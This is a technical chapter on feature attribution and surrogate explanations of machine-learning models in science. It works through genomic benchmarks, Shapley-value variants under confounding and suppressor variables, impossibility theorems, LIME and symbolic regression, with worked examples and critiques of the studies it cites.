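A method's mathematical properties don't show whether it finds the right features in a real network with hundreds of thousands of inputs. Usually nobody knows which features are right, so researchers sometimes plant some. Reynolds and Pan did this in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025), using data from UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 British volunteers. They trained networks to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. A variant here is a position in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter, and each person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the less common letter.

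For one network, Reynolds and Pan added 400 synthetic variants, 100 of each of four kinds. Each copy of an additive variant goes with about the same difference in height. One copy of a dominant variant goes with the same height difference as two copies, while a recessive variant goes with a difference only when there are two copies. The epistatic variants came in pairs that were related to height only in combination. Recall is the share of the synthetic variants that a method ranked in the top 1% of all variants. Random ranking would give a recall of about 1%.

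For another network, the researchers added a decoy for every real variant by shuffling the variant's genotypes among participants, which destroys any relationship with height. The number of decoys near the top of a ranking is a rough estimate of how many irrelevant real variants are there too. To estimate precision, they divided the number of decoys in the top 1% by the number of real variants there and subtracted the result from 1.

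Finally, they trained ten networks on the real variants alone, each with different random starting values and a different data order. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its ten scores by their mean. A lower median of this relative standard deviation (RSD) across variants means more stable scores.

| Method | Recall, additive | Recall, dominant | Recall, recessive | Recall, epistatic | Precision | Median RSD |
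|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients with noise averaging | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Standard association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, scored almost exactly the same as integrated gradients. The standard association test in the last row missed the pairs, which is unsurprising because it fits a straight line to each variant separately. The networks and attribution methods together found about a fifth of the epistatic variants. It isn't clear whether the networks or the attribution methods missed the rest, because an attribution method can't find a variant that the network never learned to use.

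Noise averaging, or SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting scores. It raised recall by about 0.16 and precision by about 0.06 on average across the four methods. Nearly all of the gain was in the three methods that use a baseline. The plain gradient, whose scores hardly changed, still had the best combined score for recall, precision and stability, at 0.66. The other three scored 0.53 without noise averaging and 0.64 with it.

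The formulas suggest a reason why the gradient, the simplest method, won. Reynolds and Pan used each variant's most common genotype as the baseline. For the planted variants, between 64% and 90% of people would carry no copy of the less common letter, so for them xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the variant gets no score. Reynolds and Pan then averaged the size of the scores over everyone, which lowered the ranking of rare variants. The gradient is not multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Adding noise also moves people off the baseline, which may be part of why it helped the other methods so much. If this is right, the result is weak evidence about which method is better in general. Someone who wants to know which variants account for the predictions for actual people might reasonably want a rare variant to score low.

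The stability figures are less encouraging. A median RSD of 0.4 to 0.5 means a typical variant's score varied by almost half its average between networks that differed only in random details of training. Reynolds and Pan found the plain gradient the most stable by this measure, but they call it the most variable in a caption in their supplement, probably because the numbers there are not relative to the size of the scores.

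Precision also falls quickly further down the list. In the top 20% of variants, it was 0.36 for the gradient and 0.24 for integrated gradients, so most of the real variants in that group probably had no association with height. This drop would matter little to a laboratory that can follow up only a few dozen variants.

Reynolds and Pan call the planted variants causal, but they made them from people's heights. For each variant they computed

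$$z = \rho y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$$

where y is the person's adjusted height, e is random noise and ρ is the desired correlation, between 0.018 and 0.070 in size. They then converted z into 0, 1 or 2 copies. The arrow therefore runs from height to the variant, and setting the variant to another value would not change anyone's height. A method with perfect recall on this test has shown that it can recover associations, which is useful, but the test would reward it just as much for finding effects of height as for finding causes.

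### Salient features and untrained networks

The planted variants looked statistically like real ones. In pictures, some features also stand out visually, which can mislead attribution methods. In the cat and dog experiment, Clark and colleagues found that a visible watermark scored about twice the picture's average and scored highest in the networks trained without any watermarks.

They then reversed the coding of the pictures, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about equally accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and one other method, the area with the bright watermark now scored lower than the same area without it, and integrated gradients mostly shifted the same way. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is again a likely reason. If the baseline is zero, bright pixels are far from it under the usual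 coding and close to it under the reversed one.

A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. When half of the animals were darker and half of the vehicles were brighter, the networks learned to use brightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on pictures where brightness was unrelated to the answer. But for four of the five attribution methods, the brightness channel's score depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness.

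Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect the test picture rather than what the model has learned, which may be partly overstated. The AUC of their networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats in the test pictures had one. The watermark must have changed these networks' outputs even though they had learned nothing about it, so a method that gives it a high score could be describing the network correctly. The scores would still be a poor guide to which features are informative, which is what someone looking for a hypothesis wants to know. The experiments also used only one type of image network and default settings for every method.

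A more drastic test is to explain a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time linked some of the salmon's brain activity to the emotions shown, because they tested a huge number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since many of them produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. For attribution, it cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), where maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomized the network's parameters, so a map that outlines a bird may only show that the picture contains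 a bird with clear edges.

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a statistical test. Researchers choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits the network. For attribution, T could be the correlation between the scores and how much the output actually changes when one alters the features. They compute T for the trained network and for B randomized copies of it, and then

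$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized copies with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes rather than to attribution. Probes are small models that read a known quantity from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of a trained language network predicted whether a film review was positive much more accurately than guessing would. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the network, because random networks also pass along much information about the words. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from their randomized copies.

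Passing this test shows only that an explanation depends on the network's training, which the paper calls a low bar. The paper's framework also isn't meant for exploratory work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Many scientific uses of attribution are exploratory, but it would still help to know whether an untrained network would have led to the same hypotheses.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

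Even a method that describes every network perfectly can rank features differently for two networks that predict equally well. Suppose again that x₂ is always a copy of x₁, as might nearly be true of two genes that cells switch on together. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then make identical predictions on all the data. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives them scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), each of which correctly describes its model. Nothing in the data favors one model over the others, so the ranking depends on which one training happens to produce.

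Real features are rarely exact copies, but many overlap enough for this to happen. Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance*, studied it in gut bacteria, using more than 8,500 samples from 24 datasets. They trained three kinds of model, none of them neural networks, to distinguish people with and without conditions such as colorectal cancer and obesity. Two kinds combined many decision trees, and the third was a form of logistic regression. Before training, they transformed the data in one of eight ways. Some kept the relative abundance of each species in some form, while the simplest recorded only whether the species was present.

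Models that knew only which species were present were usually about as accurate as the others. The team then used SHAP to list the 25 most important species for each model. With random forests, one of the tree methods, only around half of the top 25 were the same for presence data as for abundance data. But the lists were almost identical for three transformations that keep the order of the abundances within a sample, such as taking logarithms. This makes sense because a decision tree only checks whether a value is above some threshold. So the lists changed because the amounts were replaced with presence or absence, not merely because the numbers were rescaled.

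Lists based on abundance data favored common gut species such as *Prevotella copri* and *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii*, while lists based on presence data gave more weight to some potentially harmful species, including *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, and to *Akkermansia muciniphila*, a candidate probiotic. Karwowska and colleagues warn that a list based on abundance may partly reflect which bacteria are common in everyone rather than which are specific to a disease.

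The models were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't be used to choose which list to follow up in the laboratory. Species that appear on both lists are less likely to be there because of how the data were prepared, but keeping only those can drop a species that matters if another one carries the same information. Both lists could also share an error, since even a stable and faithful score may come from a confounder such as diet. Karwowska and colleagues suggest methods that look for several sets of features with equal predictive power. With such a search, a laboratory could at least identify the species that the data can't distinguish and test them against each other.

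## When an attribution score can be read as a cause

A feature can have a large attribution score in a perfect model and no connection to the outcome at all. The earlier example of age and blood pressure shows this in three equations. Let z be the severity of a disease, which is also the outcome y, and let d be the amount by which a patient's age shifts their blood pressure. Both average zero, and they are independent of each other. The model has two inputs, the patient's blood pressure x₁ (measured from the average) and the age shift x₂:

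$$y = z, \qquad x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The model f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the age shift and predicts y without error. In a linear model, the usual Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average. A patient with z = 2 and d = 3 has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, so the scores are 5 and −3, which add up to the correct prediction of 2.

The score of −3 only describes what happens when someone edits x₂ in the input and leaves x₁ alone, which can't happen to a real patient. If a patient's age shift rose from 3 to 4, their blood pressure would also rise, to 6. The model would still output 2, but the scores would become 6 and −4. x₂ is also independent of y, and changing it would leave y as it was, so it would be wrong to conclude from the −3 that being older protects people from the disease.

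Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. For a patient with z = −1 and d = 3, the scores are 2 and −3, so the suppressor ranks first by magnitude.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues published an example of this kind in 2014, in a paper on interpreting linear models of brain-imaging data. They proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Here that gives Var(z) for blood pressure and zero for the age shift. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues extended the analysis to many popular explanation methods ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), deriving a formula for each method's scores on a slightly more general version of the example. The gradient, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and several other methods gave the suppressor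 a nonzero score.

For Shapley values, the result depended on the value function, which is the rule for filling in missing features. Marginal Shapley values, which ignore the known features when filling in the others, produce the −3 above. Conditional Shapley values take the known features into account. If z and d are normally distributed with equal variance, a patient with x₁ = 5 has an expected z of 2.5. Learning that x₂ = 3 then lowers the prediction to 2. Learning x₂ first doesn't change the prediction. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives scores of 2.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂, so the suppressor's score is much smaller in magnitude but not zero.

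Wilming and colleagues also tried a value function based on R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the features explain. The suppressor scored exactly zero when they calculated everything from one model, and below zero when they fitted a separate model to each subset of features.

Some of the methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero look at one feature at a time, for instance by averaging the predictions for all patients with the same x₂. These methods can miss interactions. If a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is independently active in half of all people, neither gene alone predicts the disease.

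Haufe and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that a method without this property can't reliably support scientific discovery. That seems right, but a method that has it can still give high scores to features that don't cause the outcome.

### Confounders and colliders

Suppose c causes both a feature x and the outcome y, with x = c + e and y = c, where e is noise with the same variance as c and both are normal. A model whose only input is x should predict x/2. When x = 4, the feature therefore gets an attribution score of 2, although setting x to another value would not change y.

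Adding the confounder to the model can help. If c = 3 for this case, the best model is f = c, and the marginal scores are correct, at 0 for x and 3 for c. The conditional scores are 1 for x and 2 for c, because x still helps to predict c when c is missing. The conditional method therefore does worse here, although it did better on the suppressor.

Blood pressure, the collider in the first example, is associated with the disease only because the disease affects it. Treating the blood pressure would not affect the disease, despite its score of 5.

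Colliders can also distort scores without being inputs, as hospital admission may have done in the pneumonia data. Suppose half of all people have condition A, half have condition B, the two are independent, and a hospital admits anyone with at least one. Among admitted patients, everyone without A has B, compared with half of those with A. Overall, two thirds have B. A model that predicts B from A would therefore give having A a score of 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, as if A protected people from B. The association is real among admitted patients, so this score meets the requirement of Haufe and colleagues, and a check on new patients from the same hospital would confirm it.

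### Correcting for causal context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a Shapley value that uses a causal diagram to remove this kind of bias when the collider is one of the features. Their main example is a simulated patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes. But at a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes works out at 99% for a patient who ate 20 units of carbohydrate and 21% for one who ate 60, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore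 make carbohydrates look protective.

The correction changes how the other features enter the calculation. To score a feature Xⱼ, an ordinary Shapley value compares predictions with and without Xⱼ, given the observed values of a set S of other features. The cc-Shapley value (for "causal context") sets those features by intervention instead:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

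The method then averages these differences over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights. Setting glucose to 130 from outside removes the arrows from breakfast and diabetes to glucose. The amount of carbohydrate then gives no information about diabetes, so the carbohydrate score is zero. Glucose keeps its positive score, and information about breakfast still makes that score more precise.

In a second simulation, a harmful cause gets a misleading score. A higher body mass index (BMI) raises the probability of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. BMI and diabetes both raise the same two measures of blood sugar. When a model's inputs include these measures, a high BMI can explain high blood sugar without diabetes, so the ordinary Shapley values for high BMI are negative. The cc-Shapley values are positive and, because nothing in this simulation affects BMI, equal BMI's actual effect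 on the probability of diabetes.

This equality doesn't hold in general. The formula intervenes on the other features but only observes Xⱼ, so an effect of the outcome can still score highly. In the breakfast example, glucose scores highly, although lowering it would not cure the patient's diabetes. Martin and Haufe chose this deliberately, because do-Shapley, which intervenes on every feature, gives both glucose and carbohydrates a score of zero. That would be correct for someone looking for a treatment but useless to someone designing a diagnostic test. The cc-Shapley scores also don't generally add up to the prediction.

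The method has been tested on real measurements once, for eight proteins that carry signals inside cells. The amount of one protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein, PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. This is weak evidence that the correction was right, because Martin and Haufe drew the samples for both calculations from a model they had built from the same causal diagram.

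### Breaking or keeping correlations

Researchers disagreed about marginal and conditional Shapley values well before anyone proposed cc-Shapley. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish a patient's actual blood pressure from the number that someone types into the computer. The typed numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the rest. An intervention on some inputs T therefore leaves the remaining inputs with their usual distribution:

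$$E[f \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{rest})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Many papers therefore call marginal Shapley values "interventional", which is easy to misunderstand. The intervention is on the model's inputs in the computer, and Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about causal relations among the real features.

They also tested both versions on linear models and found that the marginal scores had much smaller errors. But they defined the correct score as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so this result was almost guaranteed.

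On the other side, Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal values can involve impossible inputs. In census data, for example, the calculation can combine "never married" with "husband" (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019, *Asymmetric Shapley values*). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas and colleagues argue that such inputs produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

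Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right for a different purpose. Their example of being true to the model is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a different decision, so a feature the bank's model ignores should score zero. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a lending website, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, and set the top ten to their average values one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The experiment didn't address the applicants' actual risk of default.

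Their example of being true to the data uses real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because the conditional scores gave some credit to causal genes that the lasso had left out.

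Chen and colleagues got about the same improvement with marginal scores by fitting an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, whereas one step in calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

This experiment favors any method that finds associations. The simulated response depended only on the genes and noise, so there were no unmeasured confounders, and no gene's activity was a consequence of the response. A gene could be associated with the response only if it was one of the 40 or was correlated with one of them. In real patients, the disease and its treatment also change gene activity, and a conditional score would spread credit to those genes just as readily. A score can therefore be "true to the data" without identifying causes, and the age shift in the first example gets a nonzero score either way.

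### Scores that use a causal diagram

Two older methods also take causal relations among the features as input. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the usual averaging over all orders, but when a feature switches to its actual value, the features it affects change too. For their asymmetric Shapley values, Frye and colleagues keep the value function conditional and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

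Suppose a model of bike rentals predicts 10 more rentals for every degree above the yearly average temperature and ignores the season. Winter is typically 6 degrees below that average, but one mild winter day is only 2 degrees below it, so the model predicts 20 fewer rentals than average. Marginal Shapley values assign all −20 to temperature, since the model doesn't use season. Causal Shapley values assign −30 to season and +10 to temperature, so winter lowers the number of rentals and the mild weather partly makes up for it. Asymmetric Shapley values give season, the root cause, all the credit for its indirect effect through temperature, so season gets −60 and temperature gets +40.

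If season and temperature were instead correlated only because of a common cause, setting one would not affect the other, and the causal Shapley values would return to 0 and −20. Conditional Shapley values would be −30 and +10 under either diagram, because they depend only on the correlation. Heskes and colleagues applied their method to a model trained on rentals in Washington, D.C. For two days at about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December, the marginal Shapley values were nearly the same, but the causal values differed because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

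Frye and colleagues used a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. To calculate asymmetric Shapley values, they placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses directly.

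Both methods describe effects on the model's prediction, which can differ from effects on the outcome. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still make carbohydrates look protective in the breakfast example. The table shows the same thing for the patient with blood pressure 5 and age shift 3. The scores follow from each method's definition, assuming z and d are normal with equal variance.

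| Method | Blood pressure x₁ | Age shift x₂ | Causal knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 5 | −3 | None |
| Conditional Shapley | 2.25 | −0.25 | None |
| Causal Shapley | 3.5 | −1.5 | A partial order of causes, and the reason for any other correlations |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 2 | 0 | A partial order of causes |
| cc-Shapley | 2.25 | 0 | A full diagram that includes the outcome |
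| Actual effect on the disease | 0 | 0 | |

Asymmetric values do well here, but they can be fragile. If a network outputs 1 only when exactly one of two independent features is on, each feature gets a score of 1/4 when that happens. Heskes and colleagues show that adding an arrow of zero strength from one feature to the other changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and 1/2, even though the data stay the same.

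A more basic problem is how to get the diagram. Martin and Haufe recovered it from the data for 3,000 simulated systems using an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, but this works because those systems were linear, had non-normal noise and contained no hidden common causes. In most sciences, people have to supply the diagram from prior knowledge. That may be realistic for a few clinical variables, but with thousands of genes, the diagram is a large part of what biologists are trying to discover.

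### When a model's response equals a causal effect

Under certain conditions, an ordinary predictive model does give the correct causal effect of a feature. The relevant tool is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for a feature X, a computer sets X to some value x in every case, leaves the other features C as they are, runs the model, and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for other values of x:

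$$PD(x) = \int f(x, c)\,p(c)\,dc$$

Zhao and Hastie pointed out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019) that this has the same form as the formula that gave the drug's effect in the earlier example with men and women. It is called the back-door adjustment formula, and for an average outcome it reads:

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \int E[Y \mid x, c]\,p(c)\,dc$$

If the model has learned E[Y | x, c] accurately, the two are equal whenever C satisfies the back-door criterion. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* lists its two conditions:

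- C contains no descendants of X, meaning nothing that X affects directly or indirectly.
- C blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y.

The criterion doesn't require measuring every common cause. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a hidden variable Z affects X₁, and affects the outcome only through X₂ and X₃, so including X₂ and X₃ in the model is enough. But the data must contain enough cases at each relevant combination of x and c. Otherwise the average includes outputs for combinations absent from the training data, which was Aas and colleagues' objection to marginal Shapley values.

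A mediator violates the condition about descendants. Suppose each unit of a drug x improves blood pressure control m by 2 units, and the outcome is y = m − x, where the −x is a harmful side effect:

$$m = 2x + e, \qquad y = m - x$$

Raising the dose x by one unit raises m by 2, so the outcome, m − x, improves by 2 − 1 = 1. A model trained on x and m would learn f = m − x perfectly. Its partial dependence plot for x holds m at its existing values, so the plot slopes downward by 1 per unit and makes a beneficial drug look harmful. A model trained on x alone would learn the correct slope of +1, provided nothing else influences both the dose and the outcome.

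The same model's plot for m correctly rises by 1 per unit, because the model includes x, a common cause of m and y. So a model's plots can have a causal interpretation for some features but not others. A researcher who wants the effects of twenty genes may need twenty models with different inputs.

This also indicates when a Shapley value is causal. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley score is the height of the partial dependence plot at the feature's actual value minus the plot's average height. If the back-door criterion holds for that feature, the score equals the effect of setting the feature to this value rather than to its average. In the age and blood pressure example, the criterion fails for age because blood pressure is a descendant of the age shift, and it fails for blood pressure because nothing blocks the arrow from the disease to blood pressure.

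*Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes causal partial dependence plots for cases where the diagram is known. These plots adjust for a set of variables chosen from the diagram, instead of for all the other features. A related question is which measured variables cause the confounding. For example, doctors are more likely to prescribe targeted cancer drugs to patients with more advanced disease. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the difference between treated and untreated patients is from the estimated causal effect, and divides this bias among the variables with Shapley values.

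Running ordinary SHAP on a model that estimates treatment effects would not show which variables confound the treatment comparison. If tumor stage lowers survival equally with and without the drug, it cancels out of the estimated effect and can score zero, even if it confounds the comparison badly. Brockschmidt and colleagues have to assume that the measured variables are enough to remove all confounding, so their own scores can rank known confounders but can't detect a missing one.

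### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that an attribution score may not even describe how the model responds to a feature, although everything so far has assumed that it does. Their theorems apply to methods that have the completeness property and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, as a neural network could.

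A single feature is enough to show the basic idea. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and two possible models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But if x rises slightly above 1, f increases and g decreases, so the score doesn't indicate which way the output will change.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test between two hypotheses about a model, for instance that raising a certain feature would raise the output, or that it would not. They prove that for models with many features and the attribution methods their theorems cover, no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The same holds for deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature, or which change to an input would produce a desired output.

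These are worst-case results. They don't show that SHAP usually fails on the networks scientists train, and they don't apply if the model is known to be simple. In a linear model, for example, the score and the baseline together show whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The theorems also don't cover the gradient, because it isn't complete. The gradient distinguishes f from g, with slopes of 1 and −1, but it can also be wrong about larger changes.

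Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it on inputs chosen to find that out. For example, running f and g at x = 1.01 gives 1.01 and about 0.99, which answers the question about small increases. This method can take many runs if the question involves many features, but it often works better than a more complicated attribution method.

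An exact causal question also specifies what happens to the other features. "What does the model predict if the age shift rises by 1?" has two answers for the patient in the first example. The prediction falls from 2 to 1 if blood pressure stays at 5, but remains at 2 if blood pressure rises with age, as it would in the patient.

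## Surrogate models and equations extracted from networks

Attribution methods score a network's inputs. Researchers can instead fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and interpret that model. A surrogate can be a linear formula, a decision tree, a set of rules or an equation. It can describe the network near one input or across all inputs. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's.

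### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known surrogate for single predictions. LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model. To explain the prediction for an input x, a program takes these steps:

1. Make many altered copies of x, for instance by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the model on every copy.
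3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to x.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few features to the weighted outputs.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, the program looks for

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the black-box model, G is the set of allowed linear models, and π_x(z) is the weight of copy z. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of features that g uses. A common weight is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z and σ is a width chosen by the user.

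The earlier drug and booster model, f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, shows why the width matters. At (1, 1) its output is 3, which falls to 1 without the booster and to 0 without the drug. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, copies with one feature off get 1/2, and the copy with both off gets 1/4. The best linear fit is then about −0.89 + 2.33x₁ + 1.33x₂. Equal weights would give coefficients of 2 and 1, which are also the Shapley values. If the weights fell off very steeply, the coefficients would approach 3 and 2, the losses from removing each feature alone. Each set of coefficients is correct for its weighting, but someone who sees only the coefficients can't tell which weighting was used.

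LIME can expose a bad model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier made of 500 decision trees that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" in the message headers. LIME's explanations can also change between runs, because each run draws different randomly altered copies of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

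### Global surrogates

To describe a network's behavior across its whole input range, a researcher runs it on many inputs and trains a surrogate, which can be a tree, linear model or rule set, to reproduce the outputs. This training does not use the real outcomes. Researchers usually measure the surrogate's fidelity with R², which here is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

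Suppose a drug lowers every patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points. Half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give the drug to 80% of them but only 20% of the others. Without the drug, young patients have a 35% risk if they are severely ill and 10% if they aren't. For old patients, the figures are 50% and 20%. A network whose only inputs are age group and drug use learns the correct average risk in each of the four groups. If there are as many old patients as young ones, the best linear surrogate is

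$$\text{risk} = 14.25 + 11.5 \times \text{drug} + 12.5 \times \text{old}$$

| Patients | Network's prediction | Surrogate's prediction | Risk if doctors set drug use for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no drug | 15% | 14.25% | 22.5% |
| Young, drug | 25% | 25.75% | 17.5% |
| Old, no drug | 26% | 26.75% | 35% |
| Old, drug | 39% | 38.25% | 30% |

The surrogate's predictions are always within 0.75 points of the network's, and its R² is 0.992. But it makes the drug appear to add 11.5 points of risk, because neither model includes severity, which is a confounder. A tree with four leaves would match the network perfectly and still make the drug look harmful.

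### Causal graphs extracted from a network

A surrogate can also be a causal graph with equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that such a graph can be the start of a scientific explanation. On the account Buijsman adopts, explaining something means giving its causes and being able to say what would have happened if they had been different.

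Researchers can build networks specifically to find causal graphs. Some methods look for patterns of independence. For example, if asthma and severe pneumonia are unrelated in the whole population but related among hospital patients, the arrows should point from both of them to admission. This inference assumes no unmeasured confounders and needs at least three variables. Other methods score whole graphs by how well they fit the data, so they always return one. Buijsman reports that one of these methods, in 100 runs on the same data, found a true arrow 54 times and its reverse 35 times. It also included one nonexistent arrow in 95 runs, so agreement between runs doesn't show that an arrow is real.

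But most scientific networks are trained only to predict. Newer methods extract causal equations from these networks too, but Buijsman expects the equations to have serious faults and often to miss confounders and colliders. In the drug example, severity can't appear in the extracted graph because it isn't in the network. In the earlier example with blood pressure and age, a graph that copied the network's calculation would have an arrow from blood pressure to the disease, which is backward. Predictive networks also tend to violate physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and equations extracted from such a network would describe a physically impossible system.

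Buijsman therefore treats extracted graphs as candidates that need correction. This seems reasonable where experts know the subject well. A doctor who saw an arrow from the drug to death would probably ask which patients get the drug. Experts would find it much harder to notice that something was missing from a graph of thousands of unfamiliar genes.

### Searching for an equation

Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. A typical program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition into random formulas, keeps the ones that fit best, recombines them and repeats. Longer formulas usually fit better, so the program also has to reward simplicity. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, choose the formula with the highest value of

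$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta\,\text{complexity}}$$

This is the proportional drop in error for each unit of added complexity, compared with the next simpler candidate.

The number of possible formulas grows so quickly that searching for one that fits the raw data is often impractical. Cranmer and colleagues instead train a network made of separate parts and then find a formula for each part. If a law combines two functions with a billion candidate formulas each, a joint search has to consider 10¹⁸ combinations, but two separate searches consider only two billion formulas in total.

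They used graph networks, which fit many problems in physics. One part of the network computes a "message", a list of numbers, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages to each particle, and another part turns the total into the particle's acceleration. A physicist would similarly calculate the force between each pair, add the forces on each particle and divide by its mass. But training only rewards correct accelerations, so the messages need not be forces.

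Cranmer and colleagues trained these networks on simulations of four or eight particles under known laws, including gravity, springs and electric charge. When each message could contain 100 numbers, the messages had almost no linear relationship to the true forces, with an R² between 0.00 and 0.04. When each message could contain only two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the space, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00. With so little room, the network had to pass on something equivalent to the force. For gravity in three dimensions, symbolic regression then gave

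$$\frac{m_2\,(0.021\,\Delta x - 0.077\,\Delta y)}{r^3}$$

where m₂ is the other particle's mass, r is the distance to it, and Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes. This is the correct inverse-square law, measured along a tilted axis. Other searches failed, especially for networks with less compact messages.

The team also applied the method to a problem without a known answer. They trained a network to predict how dense the matter is around each of 215,854 clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe, then extracted a formula from the network. The formula's average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In another test, they left the densest 20% of clumps out of the training data. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the excluded clumps, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

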